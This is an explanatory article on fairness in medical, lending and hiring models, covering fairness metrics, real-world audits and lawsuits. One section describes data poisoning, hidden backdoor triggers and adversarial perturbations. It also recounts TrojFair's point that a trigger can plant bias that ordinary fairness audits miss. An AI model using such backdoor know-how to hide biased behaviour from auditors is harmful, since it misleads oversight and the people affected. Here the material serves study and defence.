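# Fair Deep Learning in Medicine, Lending and Hiring: Inherited Bias, Fairness Algorithms and Their Resistance to Attack

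## How a model becomes biased and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally, and of how to correct those that do not. The field grew as hospitals, lenders and employers automated parts of their work with machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave an early mathematical definition of fair treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) added two more, which researchers still use. Researchers have more recently begun to study whether a model that meets such definitions still meets them after someone has tampered with it.

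### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category, such as "malignant" or "benign", "will repay" or "will default", and "interview" or "reject". Most classifiers compute a score, a number that rises with the likelihood of one of the outcomes, and compare it with a threshold. Hardt and colleagues write the decision as Ŷ = 1 if R > t and Ŷ = 0 otherwise, where R is the score, t the threshold and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") the prediction. Their case study is the FICO score, the credit score that American lenders use to predict default.

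Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to get a score. It assumes a linear relationship between the inputs and the log-odds of the event, according to the online textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A lender who uses income, debt and years of employment as inputs gets three weights and a constant that anyone can read.

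A deep neural network stacks many such steps. Each layer computes many weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the score. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, one batch of examples at a time, to reduce the error on the labelled data. The trained network may have millions of weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning on its own, which is a large part of why researchers tend to judge a deep model's fairness from its outputs.

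People choose the threshold, and 0.5 is a common default. Suppose a dermatology model estimates a 0.3 probability that a mole in a photograph is malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the patient goes home. A clinic that fears missed cancers more than needless biopsies might set the threshold at 0.1, and the same photograph would then lead to a referral. A lender approves applicants whose scores reach its threshold. A recruiter with twenty interview slots takes the twenty highest-scoring candidates, so the threshold is in effect the twentieth candidate's score.

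Moving the threshold trades one kind of error against another. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, or at least reduces neither.

### How bias gets in

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes a "machine learning loop" that runs from the state of society through measurement and models to action, followed by feedback. Bias can enter at several points in the loop. The examples here are invented unless a source is named.

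Bias can enter a model through its labels. A label is the "right answer" attached to each training example, and often it only records what somebody decided. Suppose an employer trains a screening model on ten years of applications marked "hired" or "not hired". If managers in those years rejected women they would have hired had they been men, the model will learn to do the same. A test against labels from the same files will then count those biased rejections as correct.

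A group can also be missing or nearly missing from the data. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so improving accuracy on a small group lowers that average only slightly. If dark-skinned patients supply 5% of the photographs in a skin-cancer dataset, getting 40% of their cases wrong adds only two percentage points to a model's overall error.

A model can also become biased through proxies, inputs that stand in for something else, such as race or sex. Researchers call deleting these attributes from the data fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues call it ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning that other features predict the deleted one. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard example of zip codes, which correlate strongly with ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues take their example from a 2010 *Wall Street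 Journal* article on a tracking network that sorted website visitors by browsing, location and shopping habits into 66 market segments, one of them named "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used the segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor, and the worry was that this could steer minorities towards worse offers without anyone recording their race.

Deleting the trait has a practical cost too. Without a record of who belongs to which group, nobody can check how the groups fare.

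The last source of bias is an earlier model. Most developers adapt a pre-trained model, which has already learned from a huge collection of images or text, with a few thousand examples of their own rather than train a deep network from scratch. For example, a recruitment firm might adapt a language model whose training text mostly refers to engineers as "he". The adapted model can keep that association even if the firm's own examples are perfectly balanced. Bias that a model takes on from its data, its labels or an earlier model is called inherited bias.

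### Two groups of loan applicants

The main fairness measures are calculated from counts. Suppose a lender's model evaluates 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 would repay; the model approves 54 of them, along with 8 of the 40 who would default. In group B, 40 would repay; the model approves 28 of them, along with 12 of the 60 who would default.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
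|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 0.20 |
| Approval rate | 62 of 100 (0.62) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 0.22 |
| True positive rate | 54 of 60 (0.90) | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 8 of 40 (0.20) | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 0 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 54 of 62 (0.87) | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 0.17 |

Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for one whom the model approves, and G for the group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

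P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The fairness gap on this measure is the absolute difference between the two sides, here 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22.

US employment practice compares the same two rates by dividing the lower by the higher. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The loan model's ratio is 0.40 / 0.62, or about 0.65, well below 0.8. The rule covers hiring and promotion, so it doesn't directly apply to lending and serves here only as a comparison.

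The same disparity can look small as a difference and large as a ratio. If a hiring tool selects 3% of one group and 1% of another, the parity gap is only 0.02, but the second group is selected at one third the rate of the first, a ratio of 0.33.

Even in hiring, the four-fifths rule has exceptions. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, an employer who picks three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, but picking one more woman would have erased the difference. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, describes the guideline as a practical device and not a legal definition. Programmers have applied it less carefully. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced how the "80% rule" became a metric called "disparate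 impact" in fairness software, and they object that the metric conflicts with the legal terms it borrows.

In law, disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without any proof of intent. Adverse-impact analysis, as the National Law Review explains, is only the statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ. The EEOC applied this law to software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document on selection tools that use artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported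 a projected date of November 2026 for final action. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The ratio remains in the research literature regardless of what happens to the guidelines.

### Counting only those who qualify

Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and colleagues, have two complaints about demographic parity, and the loan example shows both.

A lender can reach parity and still treat a group badly. The lender could close the gap by approving 22 more people from group B, all of whom would default. Approval rates would then match at 0.62, but the 12 creditworthy applicants whom the model had wrongly refused would still have no loan, and 34 people in group B would have loans they could not repay. Hardt and colleagues note that something like this can happen without ill will when there is little training data for one group, because the model can tell good risks from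 bad in the other group but is close to guessing in this one.

Parity also rules out a perfect model. A lender who knew who would repay would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. The parity gap would be 0.20, hardly better than before, and the ratio of 0.67 would still fail the four-fifths test.

Their alternative is to compare like with like. Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly qualify and requires the model to accept them at the same rate in each group:

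P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The true positive rate is 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B, a gap of 0.20. The model therefore rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and three times that share, 30%, in group B.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who do not qualify, so that false positive rates must match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

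The loan model meets half of this requirement, since its false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups. To get a single figure, *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) takes the larger of the two differences between groups, which is 0.20 here. Other researchers average the two, which would give 0.10 for the same model, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

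A group's approval rate is a mixture of its two error-related rates, weighted by how many people would repay:

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Group B's approval rate is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40. If its true positive rate rose to group A's 0.90 and nothing else changed, its approval rate would be 0.48. So 0.08 of the 0.22 gap arises because the model approves a smaller share of good borrowers in group B than in group A. The other 0.14 comes from the difference in base rates and would remain in a model with equalized odds at these true and false positive rates.

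Whether the remaining 0.14 is unfair depends on how far one trusts the label. Hardt and colleagues argue that a predictor that matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Their argument is persuasive when Y is a fact such as repayment, although past discrimination may be part of why one group has less money to repay with. It is much less persuasive when Y records a manager's opinion, because equal opportunity then means equal treatment for the people the manager already favoured. A bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its labels are incomplete. The example assumes that 40 people in group B would repay, but a real lender has to estimate that number.

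The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of measure, based on how often people who receive the same score or decision go on to have the outcome. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. The equivalent for a yes-or-no decision is that approved applicants in each group repay at the same rate. The table fails this test, since 87% of group A's approved borrowers repay but only 70% of group B's do. When base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot meet all of these definitions at once.

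Both the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap run from 0 to 1. Chan and Tong show that both reach 1 when the prediction depends only on group membership. Here that would mean approving everyone in group A and no one in group B. Such a model would still classify 120 of the 200 applicants correctly, the 60 in group A who repay and the 60 in group B who would have defaulted. The original model classifies 162 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect unfairness.

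One limit of these measures is that they are noisy in small samples. The true positive rate for group B is calculated from 40 people, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.20 gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. If a test set includes only a handful of patients from a minority group, the measured gap can be large or small by chance.

The other, more fundamental limit is that these measures can't identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint pattern of group, outcome and prediction, not on the inputs or the workings of the model. This makes them useful to an outside auditor, who may never see how a commercial score works. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce the same pattern. An auditor therefore can't tell from the table alone whether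 the loan model's 0.20 gap came from a proxy, thin data or a biased pre-trained model.

### Fairness to individuals

All the measures so far are group fairness measures: they compare averages. Individual fairness asks whether similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues make this precise with two distances. One, d(x, y), states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as possible. The other, D, states how different their chances of each outcome are. A classifier M is fair if, for every pair of people,

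D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When there are only two outcomes, the simpler of the paper's two versions of D is the difference between two applicants' probabilities of approval. If the applicants are 0.1 apart in creditworthiness and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%.

An ordinary threshold breaks the rule that similar people should be treated similarly. With a cutoff of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.501 is certain to get the loan and one who scores 0.499 is certain to be refused, although the two are almost the same. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier assign each person a probability of each outcome, and they search for the assignment that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss while satisfying the rule for every pair of people. A fair classifier always exists, since treating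 everyone identically satisfies the rule, so the aim is to find one that is also useful.

The method needs the distance d, which is rarely available, so somebody must decide how similar two borrowers or two patients are. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the metric or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the metric public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Hardt and colleagues cite the same difficulty as a reason to work with outcomes instead.

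Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition leads to equal acceptance rates only if the two groups are already distributed alike under the metric d. If d tracks ability to repay, groups with base rates of 0.60 and 0.40 are not distributed alike. The survey on edge machine learning describes a variant called counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with the same person as they would have been with a different protected trait. This definition is demanding because it requires a causal model of what else would have changed.

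### Tampering, and the question that "TrojFair" raised

Everything above assumes that nobody is trying to make the model unfair, but security researchers also consider deliberate attacks. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on artificial intelligence (NIST, 2025) covers both tampering with training data and "evasion", which means deceiving a finished model. Three attack methods matter for fairness.

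In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or Trojan, is a pattern planted during training, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally until an input contains that pattern. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker makes a small, deliberate change to an input without altering the model. NIST illustrates this kind of attack, known as evasion, with stray road markings that could send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic.

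The measures in this section can miss bias that only appears when a hidden trigger is present. An auditor computes fairness gaps from ordinary test cases, which contain no trigger, so the gaps may be small and the auditor would have no reason to look further.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) observed in *TrojFair* that deep learning was being used in diagnosis, loan approval and recruitment, and that many algorithms had emerged to make it fair. They wrote that the resilience of the resulting models to malicious attack "has never been thoroughly explored", though their reference list includes earlier attacks, two of them with "fair machine learning" in the title. They considered those attacks inadequate because most needed the person's group as an explicit input, which suits tables better than photographs, and some reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

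Whether the claim holds depends on which experiments count, because it combines three conditions that a study can meet separately: the attacked model is deep, it was trained with a fairness algorithm to shrink its gaps between groups, and the data come from medicine, lending or hiring. An attack that works on a logistic regression with a dozen inputs may behave differently on a network with millions of weights. Fairness algorithms often change how much influence each group's examples have, which could weaken or strengthen an attack. Many fairness experiments use faces or criminal records, and their results are only indirect evidence about a model used in a hospital.

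*TrojFair* meets some of these conditions. It attacked deep networks, and two of its three image collections show skin conditions, while the third shows faces. But its experiments included no fairness algorithm, so they did not test whether fairness-trained models resist the attack. Two years later, Chan and Tong also attacked ordinary models, because fairness methods work only where someone chooses to apply them and many models in use have none. That is a sensible reason to study ordinary models, but a hospital that has applied a fairness algorithm still cannot learn from these experiments whether its model would survive an attack.

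## Measurements of systems in use

Researchers can check whether an automated system treats groups differently by comparing the decisions it has made about real people. Few get to do this, because vendors rarely give outsiders access to their models or records. Those who got access found gaps between groups in medicine, lending and hiring, but none identified the system they measured as a deep network.

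### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores that one widely used commercial product gave to primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

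The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to medical records to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

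The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this affected places on the programme. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and a given score corresponded to similar costs for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments,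 distrust of the health system and doctors' own treatment of Black patients. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of cost ranks Black patients below equally sick White patients on average. An auditor who only compared the scores with actual costs would have found them well calibrated and missed this disparity.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label, using the hospital's data, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

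| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%, and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. That share is still well below the simulation's 46.5%. But the simulation sorted patients by the illnesses they later had, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7% is probably the better guide to what a new label can achieve.

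The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in stored records, and the paper does not report measurements of a revised product in a hospital.

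Obermeyer and colleagues describe the product's inputs and label but not its type of model. The type hardly matters for this bias, because any model that predicted cost accurately, deep or not, would have had it.

### What a more flexible model does to borrowers

In lending, the type of model may matter more. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied who gains when a lender replaces an older statistical method with machine learning. They used US mortgage records to predict default with logistic regression and with a more flexible method, mainly a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees and is not a deep network. Switching to the more flexible method was less likely to lower the predicted default risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers.

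This could happen in two ways. A flexible model can capture relationships that a straight-line formula misses, for example that high debt is far riskier at low incomes than at high ones. It can also infer a borrower's race from a combination of other inputs, even if no single input reveals it. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to flexibility. If they are right, most of the change would remain after removing proxies.

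They then simulated a market in which lenders set prices using each model. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they report that machine learning made interest rates more unequal among people who got mortgages but benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend. Both can happen because a model that distinguishes more finely between borrowers can lead lenders to approve people they would have refused under the old model, but charge them higher rates. The study used real loans but simulated the lending decisions, so it provides evidence about how changing the model would affect lending but doesn't measure any lender's conduct.

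### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an online platform that scores consumer loan applicants for banks, using machine learning and some unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using college data could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports.

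Before the testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' income instead of by their students' average admission-test scores. It also made an adjustment that put minority-serving colleges, as a group, level with the rest. The monitor did not test the earlier version, so nobody outside the company knows how much these changes helped.

Relman Colfax explained in its 2021 report how the system works. A model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing program turns those predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if the rate is below a lender's maximum. The same bias in the model can therefore lead to more refusals at a lender with a low maximum and to approvals at higher interest rates at a lender with a high one.

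The monitor, Relman Colfax, compared approval rates as in the four-fifths rule, but with a stricter threshold of 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below this threshold in early 2021 and still below it a year later. No other group tested fell below it, and differences in interest rates were too small to meet the firm's threshold for concern. The public reports omit the ratios as commercially sensitive. Relman Colfax noted that such gaps are not unusual in credit models and do not prove a violation of the law.

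The firm also found no single input that worked mainly as a stand-in for race. But it tested inputs one at a time, and a machine-learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into one that works mainly as a stand-in for race.

Under US fair-lending law, it also matters whether a less discriminatory model would serve the lender's needs equally well. To find one, the monitor trained many versions of the model on different subsets of the inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two of them. "Model 2" narrowed the approval gap and predicted default about as well as the original. It would have increased the number of accepted loans by 3.7% and reduced the expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors by about 3.6%. "Model 4" would have raised every group to at least 0.90, with 10.5% more accepted loans and about 12.2%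 less expected profit. The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions are exactly right, although the firm acknowledged that they are not.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Upstart compared the two models directly and counted any reliable shortfall against the alternative. The monitor argued that an alternative is good enough if its performance falls within the range of uncertainty around the original's. To support this, it trained two stand-in models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on the chosen error measure when tested on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor disclosed that it had used later data to choose which inputs to remove, which is a flaw in the experiment. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a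 small loss of accuracy in development will persist in use.

The disagreement was unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It also reported developing a search method based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and the first is trained to reduce them. The monitor did not check that method, so the reports do not show whether it narrowed the gap.

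The monitor built its stand-in models with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. The public reports don't name the type of model Upstart itself uses.

### What the records leave out

Lenders' records lack outcomes for the people they refused. In the earlier loan example, a real lender would see only the 40 approved applicants in group B, of whom 28 repay. If u is the number of good borrowers among the 60 it refused, the true positive rate is

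28 / (28 + u)

The example assumed that u was 12, which gives a rate of 0.70. The rate would be 0.85 if u were 5 and 0.48 if u were 30. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both depend on u, which is unknown, so an auditor can't calculate either from a lender's records without estimating it. Approval ratios are convenient despite their weaknesses because they don't require outcome data.

The monitor found that Upstart's model had predicted too many defaults among people who received loans in 2017 and early 2018. If it made the same error about applicants it rejected, some of them would have repaid, and the profit estimates for the alternative models leave out that income.

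The hospital study largely avoids this problem because the hospital kept health records on patients whether or not they entered the programme. A milder form remains, because the count of chronic conditions leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients were diagnosed less often, the true difference in health was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

Auditors also have to guess who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, American lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race. For Upstart, the monitor relied on estimates from surnames and addresses. An applicant rated 50% likely to be Black and 50% likely to be White counted as half a person in each group. Adding the same outcome to both groups' averages tends to pull them together, which can hide part of a real gap. The method can also exaggerate a gap if the people it misclassifies differ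 from the rest of their group. The monitor inferred sex from first names, with a cutoff of 80% probability.

The cause of a gap is even harder to establish. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace theirs because they had the inputs, the label and the later health of the same patients. The Upstart monitor did not adjust for credit history or income, since doing so could hide the effect it was looking for. Its ratio therefore reflects both any effect of the model and existing differences in applicants' finances. In a statement quoted by National Mortgage News, Upstart blamed an industry-wide problem "driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". That may well be true, but it does not settle whether Upstart could have used a fairer model.

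### One vendor, many employers

Employers often buy screening software from the same few companies, which raises the worry that many firms will wrongly reject the same applicant. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was turned down by one firm after another. He learned that all of them used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mathematically modelled each firm's choice between a more accurate shared ranking and a less accurate private one that does not repeat other firms' mistakes.

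Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, provided the first large field dataset. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at them. The paper does not name the type of model.

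Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, as Bommasani and colleagues did. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Pooling the positions hid these gaps, and the official worked example for New York City's bias audits appears to pool data in the same way.

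These results are relevant to fairness algorithms because pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before releasing it. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven of its models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. But the data cover more than 500 models, and nobody has shown that the constraint was working in those with the largest gaps. Still, it seems that a gap can open in use after a developer has closed it in training. One plausible reason is that job applicants differ from the people on whom the developer tested the model.

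About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers think this makes their figures too low, since they had to exclude positions with few applicants whose race was known. They found little adverse impact by sex.

The researchers also followed individuals across applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough guide, if every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, about 3% of people would fail all four and about one in 6,000 would fail all ten. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and repeated rejection was more common than that baseline at every number of applications. However, more than 35,000 people applied to four positions and only 522 to ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once.

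When employers share a vendor, applicants are more likely to be rejected repeatedly, for two reasons. At least 42 models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the identical score twice, although this affected very few people. More often, different models scored the same game results. The vendor stores these results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can count against an applicant for most of a year.

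It is less certain that the shared vendor causes the repeated rejection. Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, and employers would tend to reject them even if each used a separate method. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found no more repeated rejection there than chance would produce. But Kline and colleagues had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive to employers, which removes one of the main reasons employers would agree on whom to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from the vendor.

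In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics assessed 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

### Compared with human decisions

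A biased system may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The best field evidence on this comes from mortgages, where some lenders decide face to face and others online. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed equivalent risks. Many of the loans went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that take on the default risk for a fee based largely on the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. A lender that has paid this fee has little risk-based reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same credit-score and loan-to-value bands.

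Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The extra cost exceeded $450 million a year. Online lenders had gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing of such loans in 2018 and 2019.

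The evidence on approvals is more favourable to algorithms. In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders. They suggest that removing face-to-face contact helps. However, borrowers choose their lender, and those who apply online may differ from other applicants in ways the data do not record. The study sorted lenders by how they do business rather than by the model they use, so it doesn't show whether any of them used a deep network.

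Doctors at the hospital could have corrected the flawed score but barely did. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If an algorithm with a better label had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%. However, the doctors were working from a list that the biased score had produced, so this is a poor test of how they would have chosen without it.

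Whether algorithms make better or fairer hiring decisions than people remains an open question. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and other research in which people who worked with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who worked alone. Their own data contain no human decisions. They note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, but this figure is not directly comparable with the higher 10.6% for pymetrics. Kline and colleagues used fictitious applicants with comparable qualifications, so a difference in how employers treated them is direct evidence of discrimination. The pymetrics figure compares everyone who applied, whatever their suitability for the job.

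## Lawsuits and regulators' cases

Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over records that researchers can only request. The best-known American case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Two lending cases have ended, one in a settlement and the other with a regulator clearing the lender.

### What a claimant has to prove

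A disparate-impact claim requires proof of a significant disparity that affects a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between the two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It doesn't require proof of intent.

A claimant who proves all three can still lose. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, an employer can defend a practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The claimant can then try to show that a less harmful alternative would have served the employer equally well. In an age discrimination claim, the employer only needs to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

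This defence matters because a model can produce a disparity even if its error rates are the same for both groups. If group B's true positive rate in the earlier loan model rose to match group A's, the approval ratio would still be only 0.77 (0.48 / 0.62). A hiring model with that ratio would fail the four-fifths test, and the employer might have to justify using it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One of the software's features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two other features, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests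 past applicants to recruiters.

The parties first disputed whether Mobley could sue Workday, a software vendor that had never been his prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that it could be an "agent", since employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let those of disparate impact proceed.

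A judge at that stage asks only whether the allegations are plausible. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin cited the number of rejections, emails that arrived within an hour of an application or outside business hours, and the allegation that Workday's systems relied on biased training data. These facts are weak evidence of bias. An employer's simple rule, such as refusing anyone without a required licence, would also produce an instant rejection at night.

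A long run of rejections is not very informative either. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance, about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. But some people have much lower chances than others, and people who find a job usually stop applying, so most of those who reach 100 applications have had little success.

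In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It was open to applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that they all shared the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard a "low bar", and according to the order, the only consequence was that potential members would be sent notices. More than 15,000 people have joined.

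The age claim also depends on whether the federal age-discrimination statute allows job applicants to sue over disparate impact. Workday argued that it does not, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed in March 2026, partly because of the EEOC's longstanding reading of the statute (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360. A later appeal could still end the age claim without anyone having measured the software's effect.

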